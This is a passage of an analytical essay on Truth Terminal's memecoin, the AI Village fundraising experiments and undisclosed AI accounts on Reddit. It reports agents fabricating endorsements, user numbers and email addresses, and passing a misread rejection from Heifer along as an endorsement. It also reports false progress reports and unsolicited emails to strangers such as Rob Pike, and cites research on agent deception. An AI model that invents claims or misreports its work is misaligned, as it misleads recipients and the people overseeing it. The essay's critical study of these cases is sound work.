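| Endorsed it | The bot, after Ayrey's question | Nothing | The posts on X, and Ayrey's word that the model wrote them |
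| Held the keys | Ayrey | The bot's wallet received GOAT on 12 October and had sold none by the 16th | That Ayrey controlled the wallet |
| Bought it | The owners of about 20,000 addresses | The time and size of each trade | Who they were and why they bought |

The identity of the token's creator is the least certain part of the story. ForkLog reports that the wallet that created GOAT also launched a coin called Gospodin, named after the bot's fictional pet. This suggests that the creator was following the account closely, as a fan, an opportunist or someone close to the project might. I see no particular reason to doubt Ayrey's denial, but the ledger would look much the same if it were false. An investigator would try to trace the wallet's first SOL. If it came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange might have the account holder's name on record.

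Ayrey's own trading raises a similar problem. On 21 October he disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, and said he had received the tokens as gifts and never traded them. The ledger can confirm that a given address sold nothing, but not that its owner sold nothing, because one person can have several addresses.

The number of holders calls for the same caution, because one person can control hundreds of addresses and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers at a single address. Unchained found that the top 50 addresses held 30.5% of GOAT, but this doesn't show how many people owned that share.

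### Did the bot move the market?

The reconstruction concludes that AI "can successfully manipulate markets". Its example is a token called Russell, which rose by 30% within hours of the bot's brief endorsement on 21 October. A rise that size may not take much money for a small token. In a pool like the one above, buyers would need to add about 14% to the SOL (√1.3 ≈ 1.14), or about $7,000 if the pool holds $50,000 in SOL.

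On 20 October, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops" in a post about meditating monks, and dozens of people on X suspected that a person was writing the posts. GOAT's price then fell by half, or by nearly 60% according to The Defiant. Ayrey explained that the model continues whatever text it has been reading, so its spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter. The price partly recovered.

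If the typo did cause the fall, buyers were paying partly for the belief that an AI was behind the posts. The bot would then have affected the price more as the subject of a story than as a persuasive writer. The evidence for the connection is the timing and what people posted, and memecoins can lose half their value for more ordinary reasons.

Andreessen probably also moved the market. The Information reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers before he found it. Pirate Wires reports that he was among those first few dozen and that the bot had 8,000 followers after a week. In October it had 63,400. When GOAT took off, Andreessen wrote that he had not helped to create it, played no role in it and owned none. Ansem, a well-known trader, replied with astonishment that Andreessen had created the first real AI memecoin and owned none of it, so even the denial added to the excitement.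 Hayes predicted that GOAT would reach $1 billion.

A token called ai16z rose in value after Andreessen mentioned it, without the bot's endorsement. It belonged to an investment fund with an AI modelled on his writings. Its market capitalisation reached nearly $100 million and then fell to about $50 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million*. GOAT had already made AI tokens fashionable, so his mention may not account for the whole rise.

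The traders themselves made the token, showed it to the bot and gave the bot a stake in it. They also made thousands of other coins in the bot's honour, and very few became famous. Failure is normal on Pump.fun. Kamat (2026), in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, recalls reporting that only 0.198% of those launches "graduated" within 24 hours, meaning that they attracted enough buying to move to an open exchange. With so many attempts, a few will succeed spectacularly, and people can easily find a cause for each success afterwards.

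I think the bot's endorsement mainly determined which Goatse coin people bought, and that attention from Andreessen, Hayes and the traders had more to do with how high the price went. The ledger could help test this. The token existed for at least two hours before the endorsement, so a researcher could compare buying in that period with buying just afterwards, then do the same for Andreessen's and Hayes's posts. A better test would compare all the tokens the bot endorsed with similar ones that people showed it but it ignored.

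### The hijacking and the imitators

On 28 October Ayrey lost access to his personal X account, not the bot's. Someone used the account to promote a scam that took in about $400,000, according to Protos. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the hacker was a man in Australia who gambled the money away in online casinos. Protos reports that some people doubted the hijacking had happened, after so many exaggerated claims about the bot. The ledger can be used to trace the victims' money, but not to identify who was logged in to X.

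Ayrey said that the bot had created a website for GOAT and helped register its domain name. Protos objects that the registration depended on Ayrey's two-factor login, and that a person had to fix a technical problem with the registrar. Before the problem was fixed, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors.

People also pressured the bot directly by tagging it constantly and sending tokens to its wallet in the hope of a mention. Pirate Wires reports that it once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey would have had to approve that post if he was still reviewing every one.

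Fartcoin, whose name also appears in the Backrooms conversations, was the most successful of the coins that followed GOAT. It reached $2.4 billion in January 2025, well above GOAT's peak. Other projects copied the idea of an AI with a financial role. An account called Luna endorsed tokens, as Truth Terminal had. The creator of the fund ai16z planned to have an AI run it on the advice of its token holders, giving more weight to those with larger holdings or better past recommendations.

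Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* calls such marketing "AI-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, and argues that people were behind all of it. Traders later made tokens around Moltbook too.

### Who holds the money

On 21 October 2024 Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent process for making decisions. He also promised not to trade on his inside knowledge of how the bot worked.

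Ayrey had good reason to be careful, because no law would treat the bot as the owner of its wallet. Protos argues that the legal duties fell on him, including those covering truthful advertising and securities promotion. If regulators had objected to the endorsement, they would have had to pursue the person who published it.

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation and a treasury for the bot. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that the foundation could hire staff and buy processors, and that Ayrey's goal for the year was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". Pirate Wires describes a more modest arrangement, in which the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, so the bot's independence depends on how often the custodians follow wishes they disagree with.

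Ayrey also sold the bot's Fartcoin privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. A private sale makes sense for a large holding because selling through a pool would lower the price with every token sold.

The bot's stated wishes might not be a good guide for the custodians, because by March 2025 it had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

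## AI Village: agents raising money in public

Truth Terminal's money was in a wallet that Ayrey controlled. The agents in AI Digest's April 2025 trial also asked the public for money, but donors paid the charities through ordinary donation sites, so nobody in the project held any of it. AI Digest also kept a much fuller record, streaming and storing nearly everything the agents did.

### Four models and a chat room

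The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo recalls proposing it in August 2024 to Sage, the charity that runs AI Digest. The original plan was for an audience to watch 100 agents, each with its own computer and goal. Kokotajlo calls the village a "qualitative benchmark". It gives agents a vague goal and lets people see what they do with it, whereas an ordinary benchmark scores a model on well-defined tasks.

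AI Digest started the project under the name Agent Village, with four agents. They ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Each agent had its own computer, and any visitor to the site could write in their group chat. The agents had to choose for themselves which charity to raise money for.

The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. AI Digest's timeline gives a total of 66 hours over 38 calendar days from 2 April. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part throughout. AI Digest replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, o1 with o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

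### What full logs add

The AI Village's logs include unpublished material, whereas outsiders have only the Truth Terminal posts that Ayrey published, not the drafts he rejected. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which covers the whole project up to 2026, has about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 notes that agents wrote to their stored memory and 1.14 million steps of computer use with screenshots.

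To check whether an agent came up with a joke on X by itself, a researcher can find the step at which the agent typed it, then read back through the chat and the screenshots. If a visitor suggested the joke, the visitor's message will be there.

Researchers can also use the screenshots to catch false reports, since a chat log alone doesn't show whether an agent sent an email or mistakenly said it had. AI Digest warns that agents, especially older ones, sometimes misreport what happened, and it advises researchers to check what agents say they did.

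The dataset leaves out the exact prompts, and the software around the models isn't public. AI Digest provides a dated list of changes to that software so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new tool for a change in the agents' behaviour. The summaries on the village's website are weaker evidence than the logs, because an LLM wrote them without seeing inside the computer sessions.

### JustGiving, X, Reddit and the EA Forum

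The agents searched the web, o1 made a comparison spreadsheet, and they chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to young children. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set one up at the same time but failed.

JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows a target of $3,500, which the appeal gives as the cost of saving one child's life. The page lists the fundraiser as "Claude Sonnet" and the appeal never mentions AI, so someone who didn't know the name could have taken Claude Sonnet for a person. The agents made a second page, JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, for supporters in the EU who could not donate to the first. Its opening lines introduce "the Agent Village team of AI agents".

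Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ran the X account. At a visitor's suggestion, it used ChatGPT to make a profile picture of four AI agents in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Its best-received posts, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, were a series about mosquito executives who panic as donations for malaria prevention come in. That judgment comes from one of the LLM-written summaries, so somebody should check it against the like counts. The account gained hundreds of followers, but on the last day of the campaign both of the agents' X accounts were suspended or inaccessible.

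The agents divided the other social networks among themselves, and o1 got Reddit. Many subreddits accept posts only from accounts with enough karma, the points users earn from other users' votes. So o1 began commenting to build up karma, but Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before it could post a fundraising appeal. Reddit had hosted whole subreddits of bots since 2015, but those bots stayed in their own forum, while o1 was commenting among people it planned to ask for money.

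On 9 May, the final day, the agents posted *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. The post reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for Malaria Consortium, together 28.3% of a combined goal of $7,000. It also claimed that $100 could protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. At the post's own figure of $1 per child per year, $100 would protect 100 children for a year. The agents seem to have divided by $1.50, the post's price for a course of malaria drugs.

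The post had no upvotes when the campaign ended. One reader replied with a warning about JustGiving's fees.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sent out a press release and hosted a public "ask me anything" (AMA) session. AI Digest counts both among the agent's achievements but doesn't report how many people took part in the AMA or whether any newspaper used the press release.

### Where the hours went

The agents spent much of their time writing plans, progress trackers and reports for each other, until AI Digest's staff urged them to do something else. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, another LLM-written summary, the group's most effective fundraiser spent three computer sessions planning X posts before posting anything.

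The agents also had trouble sharing the documents. An agent would set a Google file so that anyone with the link could open it, but the others would still get a "Page Not Found" error. They ran tests, created more documents and emailed the help desk. Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually got an image to the others through LimeWire, another file-sharing service. On the last day nobody could open the coordination documents, so the agents pasted everything into the chat.

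Several agents failed to send emails because they typed the subject into the recipient field and the message into the subject field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further, writing a complete email to thank donors and encourage a second donation, but it made up the address. A text-predicting model can easily produce a plausible address, and nothing in the agent's loop checked that this one existed. The agent treated the failure as a technical fault until a person pointed out that the address wasn't real.

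The agents did not discover until day 35 of 38 that each of them had a separate computer. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, at first for a few seconds and eventually, Binksmith reports, for 12 hours as soon as the day's session began. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, kept running but gave the others false reports of what their fellow agents had done, and AI Digest eventually asked it to go to sleep.

Visitors both helped and distracted the agents. They shared a chat with the agents, who tended to act on whatever message had just come in. The agents played Wordle, planned a four-day trip to Warsaw, wrote maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter and tried to open an OnlyFans page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent a while exploring the connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game company EA Sports. AI Digest had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned.

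### What did $1,984 measure?

JustGiving's figure for the second page is $502.26, so the exact total was $1,983.26, which AI Digest rounded to $2,000 in its headline. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* gives only the amount after one week, $257. Most of the money came later, at a weekly rate about 50% higher than in the first week. That rate isn't very informative because there were only about 26 donations, and a single gift of $500 would have been a quarter of the total.

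The donations depended on the agents' work, since without Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pages there would have been nowhere to give. But *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) identifies the people who followed the agents' progress as the main source of donations in 2025. These people were already watching to see what four AIs would do, rather than because an agent had persuaded them that vitamin A was a good cause.

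The organisers also had a much larger audience than the agents. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* reports that the group's X account grew from about 800 to 3,800 followers in the two and a half months to 5 June 2025. TechCrunch ran a feature on the village, and a YouTube video that included it got 48,000 views. AI Digest published other popular work in the same period, so the village doesn't account for all of the new followers. Still, donors that spring were probably more likely to have heard of the agents from AI Digest or the press than from the agents' own posts.

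Visitors' help also makes the total raised harder to interpret. Binksmith writes that the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". Kokotajlo considers it a strength of the village that agents can recruit people, because they could do so in real life too, which is a fair point about realism. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), including Tekofsky, warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when people may step in, a headline result can overstate how much an agent did alone. For the 2025 campaign, readers can partly check this in the logs, which store the visitors' messages along with the agents' actions.

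A critic on the EA Forum divided the total by 240 hours of work (four agents, two hours a day, 30 days) and got $8.27 per agent per hour. The critic concluded that human fundraisers need not worry about their jobs for now, and wondered how much of the money people had given out of pity. The agents probably also cost more to run than they raised. The organisers put computing and infrastructure at about $3,700 a month, or roughly $4,700 over the 38 days, excluding staff time.

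The organisers answered a similar complaint by saying that they had never meant the village to be an efficient way of raising money. Cost is a weak objection to an experiment, but the doubt about donors' motives is more serious. The figure of $8.27 includes every dollar donated, so it overstates what the agents' work achieved if most donors gave because they enjoyed the show. When a reader asked whether anonymous humans would have raised more or less, the organisers had no prediction.

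AI Digest could have answered part of this question with little effort by using separate donation links for the village's website, the agents' X posts and the EA Forum, then counting how much came in through each. The logs can't replace that count because they record only what was on the agents' screens, not how donors reached the donation page.

### The 2026 campaign for Doctors Without Borders

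AI Digest repeated the fundraiser for the village's first anniversary in April 2026. This time the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, with a target of $5,000. The team started with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more models joined towards the end. Most of the village's other agents spent that time playing a role-playing game in a separate chat room.

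The newer agents were far more productive. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game and a memory game, made two YouTube videos, and wrote a poem that would unlock at $500 in donations. But they raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

For the first part of the campaign, the agents were aiming for the wrong number. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* that $235 from six supporters had beaten "last year's benchmark of $232" and set a new goal of $250. According to AI Digest, a staff member corrected the figure four days later. The agents had seen $232 on one page and mistaken it for the previous year's full result.

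The agents had fewer ways of reaching people than in 2025. Visitors could no longer write in the group chat, and the agents now needed approval before sending people unsolicited messages. AI Digest had added that rule because agents kept overestimating how much such messages would help the recipients. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) mentions this "strict rule". Staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, and a stranger's request for money will rarely meet that standard. A bug in the new tool for requesting approval lost all of the first day's requests.

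The agents could contact other AIs without approval, and they aimed most of their promotion at them. Tekofsky traces this to the week before the campaign, which the agents had spent talking to agents outside the village. The outreach rule probably encouraged it too. Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on such sites were mostly talking to themselves in circles and made a note of threads to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it rewrote the note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

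An AI reader can donate only through its operator. A human supporter who goes by Minuteandone advised the agents to write "Tell your human to donate", and at least one donation seems to have come through another AI. A message on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), is signed by a Claude Opus 4.6 from outside the village and "his principal Evan", and mentions the agents' earlier outreach to other AIs.

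The other messages on the page suggest why people gave. One donor wrote, "You guys are precious!!" Another had written the agents a poem. All five messages are about the agents or the experiment, and two also praise the cause. People who leave messages may be unusually fond of the agents, so donors who left no message could have had other motives.

People who had no interest in the experiment were less welcoming. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) opened its appeal on the EA Forum by saying it was one of a group of AI agents, and the forum labelled the accounts bots. Two progress updates there by Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) ended with negative scores.

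Tekofsky presents the closed chat as a way to see the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities", but the campaign still had human help. Minuteandone, a supporter, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and later reported cut-off links in the video descriptions. Minuteandone also suggested making a game and complained that an automatic thank-you letter generator felt like lying, because the letters didn't come from the agents. The agents made changes in response each time.

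### Two runs with many differences

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Agents | Four at a time, seven models in all | Four, then up to six |
| Could visitors write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Approval for contacting strangers | Not needed | Needed |
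| Followers on X | Hundreds | About ten |
| Main audience for the appeals | People | Other AIs |

The number of donors fell by about a third, and the average donation by about 60%. (The 2025 count could include a few people twice, if they gave on both pages.) Smaller donations therefore explain more of the drop in the total than having fewer donors does. This fits Tekofsky's view that people were less excited the second time, but it would also fit the absence of two or three generous donors.

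Tekofsky attributes the lack of excitement to two changes: visitors could no longer talk to the agents, and by 2026 people were using agents at work, so a fundraiser run by them was less novel. Both explanations are plausible, but other factors may also have contributed. The agents promoted the campaign mainly to readers without money, and for part of it they believed that $250 was an ambitious goal. The change of charities may also have mattered to an audience with many effective altruists, since GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommended both of the 2025 programmes.

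Any of these differences could have lowered the total, and so could chance. The models had also improved, which should have raised it. One result from each year is not enough to work out the size of each effect, or even whether the better models helped. The total would fall to a quarter if the better models doubled what the agents would otherwise have raised and the loss of the audience cut it by seven-eighths, but also if the models made no difference and the loss of the audience cut it by three-quarters.

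Tekofsky accepts this and rejects the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers. Kapoor and colleagues explain that such trials are a poor way to rank models in general because organisers run them only a few times, and the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between agents. Joel Becker, who recommended more than $70,000 in grants for the project, similarly complained in 2025 that it was unclear what to learn from the village while the effective sample was tiny and the quality of the set-up was uncertain.

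A better comparison would run both conditions at the same time. The village already divides its agents between two chat rooms, so AI Digest could put the same models in each, open one room to visitors and keep the other closed, and give each its own donation page for the same charity. Switching which room is open every week would help separate the effect of the open chat from one team's luck. A clear answer would take many weeks at 17 donors per campaign, and some donors would probably watch both rooms.

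## AI Village: messages to people who had not asked for them

Most of what the agents wrote for the 2025 fundraiser was public, and readers could scroll past it. That October they began emailing organisations and individuals, most of whom had no connection with the project.

### From Reddit to the inbox

On 20 October 2025 Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". They built a website for checking which government benefits someone qualifies for, and prepared to advertise it on Reddit. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), an LLM-written summary, describes what happened next. Reddit's network security blocked every attempt to post, and no human helper was available to post for them. On 28 October Gemini 2.5 Pro told the other agents to email non-governmental organisations (NGOs) instead. By the end of the day the agents had written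 to more than 50.

The emails brought no users, and neither did the agents' follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines. In November the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they promoted in the same way to games journalists, schools and healthcare organisations.

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published on 21 November, Tekofsky audited the emails. Over two weeks, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists. Most contained false statements. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The invented addresses were plausible, unlike the nonexistent accounts that Chirper's characters mentioned, which were probably formatting errors. Tekofsky gives no exact count of the emails containing falsehoods or of the invented addresses.

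The agents' own figures were much better. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they counted all 60 emails to healthcare organisations as delivered, and 23 of 29 to technology and gaming contacts. That total of 83 is already more than a few dozen. But "delivered" probably meant only that no bounce message had come back. The agents favoured addresses beginning with "wellness@", and a mail server can accept a message for an address that nobody reads.

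### How a rejection became an endorsement

Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, was the only NGO to give the agents a real answer. It sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tekofsky attributes to two different representatives. Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, suggests in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the reply was probably automated, in which case Heifer's staff may never have opened the tool.

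The table follows the claim as it grew. Tekofsky doesn't date the individual emails, so the later rows are in rough order of size.

| Agent | Claim about Heifer | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning | It had read and reviewed the tool | A reply declining the request |
| Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | It had "validated" the tool, which was "social proof" | Its own reading of that reply |
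| Sonnet 4.5, to the charity GiveDirectly | It had tested how fast the tool loaded | A test by another agent, o3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by email | It had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery | None |
| Haiku 4.5, by email | It had fully adopted the tool | None beyond Sonnet 4.5's claim |
| Opus 4.1, by email | It had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" | Sonnet 4.5's claim, despite Opus's own rejection |

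In the most inflated version Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the screener for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had received nothing from Heifer, so Sonnet 4.5's message was their only evidence. Once they repeated the claim, it appeared to have several sources, but all of them relied on one misread email. Kozobarich reports that the agents also saved the endorsement in memory as something to include in all future outreach. It then appeared in later prompts as an established fact.

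Opus 4.1 was in the best position to stop this, because it had interpreted its own rejection correctly and its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. It still repeated the claim in dozens of emails. The mistake also got into AI Digest's timeline, where a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that first made the claim, states that Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener".

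The same thing had happened earlier in the year with an invented contact list. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3 claimed to have 93 contacts for an event, that every other agent came to believe it, and that the group lost more than eight hours.

Passing claims from agent to agent can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzle game emails contained false claims even though no other agent had sent a misleading message. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed it nationwide, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers. Most of the agents were accurate at first and became inaccurate after five to ten emails. Promotional emails usually contain endorsements and figures, and a model that has none to report can easily make some up. The group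 chat may therefore better explain why the false claims in October were about Heifer than why the agents made false claims at all.

GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Tekofsky calls Gemini the village's most honest agent so far. But the Claude agents were often still accurate at that stage, so Gemini may have stopped emailing before it started making things up.

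### Error, hallucination or lie?

Tekofsky distinguishes errors, hallucinations and lies without formally defining them. Sonnet 4.5's misreading of the rejection is an error, because the agent drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence. The email addresses are hallucinations, details that the model produced without any source. A lie also requires intent, and Tekofsky considers one proven only if the agent expresses the intention in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and then carries it out.

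Experiments elsewhere had produced such cases, but by November 2025 Tekofsky had noticed none in the AI Village, which had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. A later review of 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries found 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, such as reporting a fake URL. Many of the summaries must concern routine clicking and typing, so this figure is not a rate of lying. The review would also have missed any intention that a model did not write down or that the summary left out.

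Opus 4.1 had been told about the rejection in its prompt for the Heifer emails, but the logs can't show whether it overlooked the rejection or disregarded it. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet described its invented user numbers as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", without mentioning that they were false.

Better evidence of intent would need a record of what the agent believed or planned just before it wrote. *When Agents Lie* describes an experiment with such a record, in which LLM agents playing repeated games wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When they broke their announcements, they had usually planned in private to do so. Where deception was most common, this was true in over 90% of cases. AI Digest could try something similar by giving Opus 4.1 its old memory and asking whether Heifer uses the screener. If the model answers no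 and then writes an email claiming the opposite, an oversight becomes a much less likely explanation.

Some researchers define deception more broadly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents by giving them broken tools or asking them for files that weren't available. The agents frequently guessed or simulated the results and reported them with confidence, which the paper calls deception. By that standard, many of the 300 emails were deceptive too. The label makes little difference to an NGO that receives a false claim, but it matters for preventing such claims. Reading the rejection more carefully might have prevented Sonnet 4.5's error, but it would not stop an agent that understood the rejection and chose to misreport it.

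### Christmas Day 2025

AI Digest did not stop the emails after the audit. On 22 December, Binksmith asked the ten agents to do random acts of kindness for "a variety of different humans", and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another LLM-written summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and 31 on the second. By Christmas Day the tally was 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Under Binksmith's rule, nearly all of the 157 didn't count. The agents' elaborate checking procedure only checked whether Gmail had sent the message.

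One of the recipients was Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the sequence by saving the data behind the village's replay page and having an AI coding tool search it. The times are in UTC:

- **18:37.** Claude Opus 4.5 reports that it has found Pike's email address in the technical record of a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It has typed the address into Gmail.
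- **18:39.** It has added a subject line, but the computer session ended before it could write the message.
- **18:42.** It has typed six paragraphs of thanks and has not yet clicked "Send".
- **18:43.** It reports success. The number of sent emails has risen from 58 to 59, and it is considering whom to thank next.

The agent paused three times with the email unsent, and each time it noted only the remaining steps. In the notes Willison reproduces, it never considers whether Pike would want the message. No person reviewed the email either.

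Pike responded on Bluesky that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. He objected to the money and "toxic, unrecyclable equipment" that go into AI, and to people having their "vile machines" thank him "for striving for simpler software". He was partly angry at the AI industry as a whole, so he might have been no happier to receive the email if a person had approved it.

Others objected specifically to the unsolicited messages. The developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop."

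Every recipient could tell that a machine was writing. The email Pike received came from an address containing the model's name, was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", linked to the AI Village and ended with a notice that the reader was interacting with an AI system. It also warned that conversations with the system were public by default. Such a notice lets people decide how to treat a message, but only after it has reached them. The signature also confused some people. Willison saw them blaming Anthropic, which made the model but had no part in running the project.

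Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* sympathises with Pike but recalls that he had designed an early bot himself, Mark V. Shaney. More than four decades ago, it posted Markov-chain text to a dating newsgroup on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, and many readers thought a person had written it. Unlike that bot, the village's agents identified themselves, but they wrote to people privately rather than in a public forum, and someone could reasonably object to either approach.

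### Who should decide to contact a stranger?

Willison thought Tekofsky's audit missed the point by concentrating on false statements. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without human review. He thought taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". The complaints about the email to Pike support his distinction, since they had nothing to do with its accuracy.

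In a reply that Willison added to his post, Binksmith said that each agent had a Google account because AI Digest wanted to see how well agents could do real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes his broader defence that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". Binksmith thought the emails had probably wasted very little time, but said that people had reacted more negatively than AI Digest predicted, so it had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. He conceded that AI Digest should probably have done this when the agents started writing to NGOs.

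Binksmith is probably right about the time, since 157 recipients spending a minute each on an email would total under three hours. But every operator can make the same argument, and sending a personal-looking email now takes almost no money or effort. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in promotional emails apparently produced by asking an AI to find 500 recipients and write to each one individually. Sloan finds these worse than an ordinary mass mailing because they are dishonest about the sender's interest in the recipient.

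Sloan's example also shows that Willison's criterion is incomplete. A person decided to send those emails, but made one decision for 500 strangers. Binksmith had also decided that the agents should do something for a variety of people. The criterion works only if someone considers each recipient and each message.

AI Digest could review every message before an agent sends it and still learn what the agent wanted to do, because a request to email Pike shows this just as well as the email itself. It would lose only the recipients' reactions, which they had not agreed to provide.

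### From a ban to approval

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and 37 minutes later he also ruled out comments and proposed changes on GitHub. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness. Willison at first thought AI Digest should disable the agents' email accounts, but realised that an agent with a browser could open another account elsewhere, so some of the protection had to come from instructions.

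The agents could still work with people who came to them. AI Digest reports that volunteers signed up for a February 2026 park clean-up, and that one cleaned a park in Philadelphia on their own initiative before the scheduled event. In March the agents' goal was to interact with AI agents outside the village. Within half an hour they had opened more than 20 issues (public notes to a project's maintainers) on outside agent projects, according to AI Digest. Some of these notes would have reached people who had not asked for them, unless AIs also maintained those projects.

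In mid-April AI Digest replaced the ban with the approval rule that applied during the 2026 fundraiser. The rule is close to what Willison had asked for, because staff see the recipient and the text before deciding. Binksmith says it also covers posts on websites meant mainly for people, but not replies to someone who wrote first. If staff refuse a request, the agent is told not to proceed, so the rule still depends on the agent obeying that instruction.

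A goal in June 2026 closely resembled the poverty goal. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes how the agents built a first-aid website with 14 topics in a week. When Binksmith asked them to reassess their approach every hour, they reported that the website's measured reach was about zero. The October emails had brought no users either, so the approval rule may have made little difference to their results. The agents were more candid than they had been in the Heifer claims, though this time they were answering the organiser's question rather than trying to persuade a stranger.

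AI Digest's rule applies only to its own agents. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email that the security expert Bruce Schneier received from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance. The sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed three rules, including never to claim to be human, but none restricted whom it could contact.

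## Undisclosed accounts among human users

In 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent over a week answering questions on r/AskReddit, a subreddit with more than 30 million users. It did not tell readers that an AI was writing the answers.

### Two bots that posted too much

Thegentlemetre ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest LLM. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports hundreds of posts at a pace of about one a minute. The account must have kept that pace only in bursts, since a full week of it would have produced more than 10,000 posts. According to The Independent, one user asked how anyone could post so many long, deep comments so rapidly.

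Philip Winston, a software engineer, thought the posts by the Reddit account thegentlemetre resembled GPT-3's writing. Another Reddit user recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The best clue was a comment about the monster Cthulhu in which the label "Phil. AI:" appeared twice in the middle of the text. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the posts came from Philosopher AI and began repairing its bot detection, after which thegentlemetre stopped posting.

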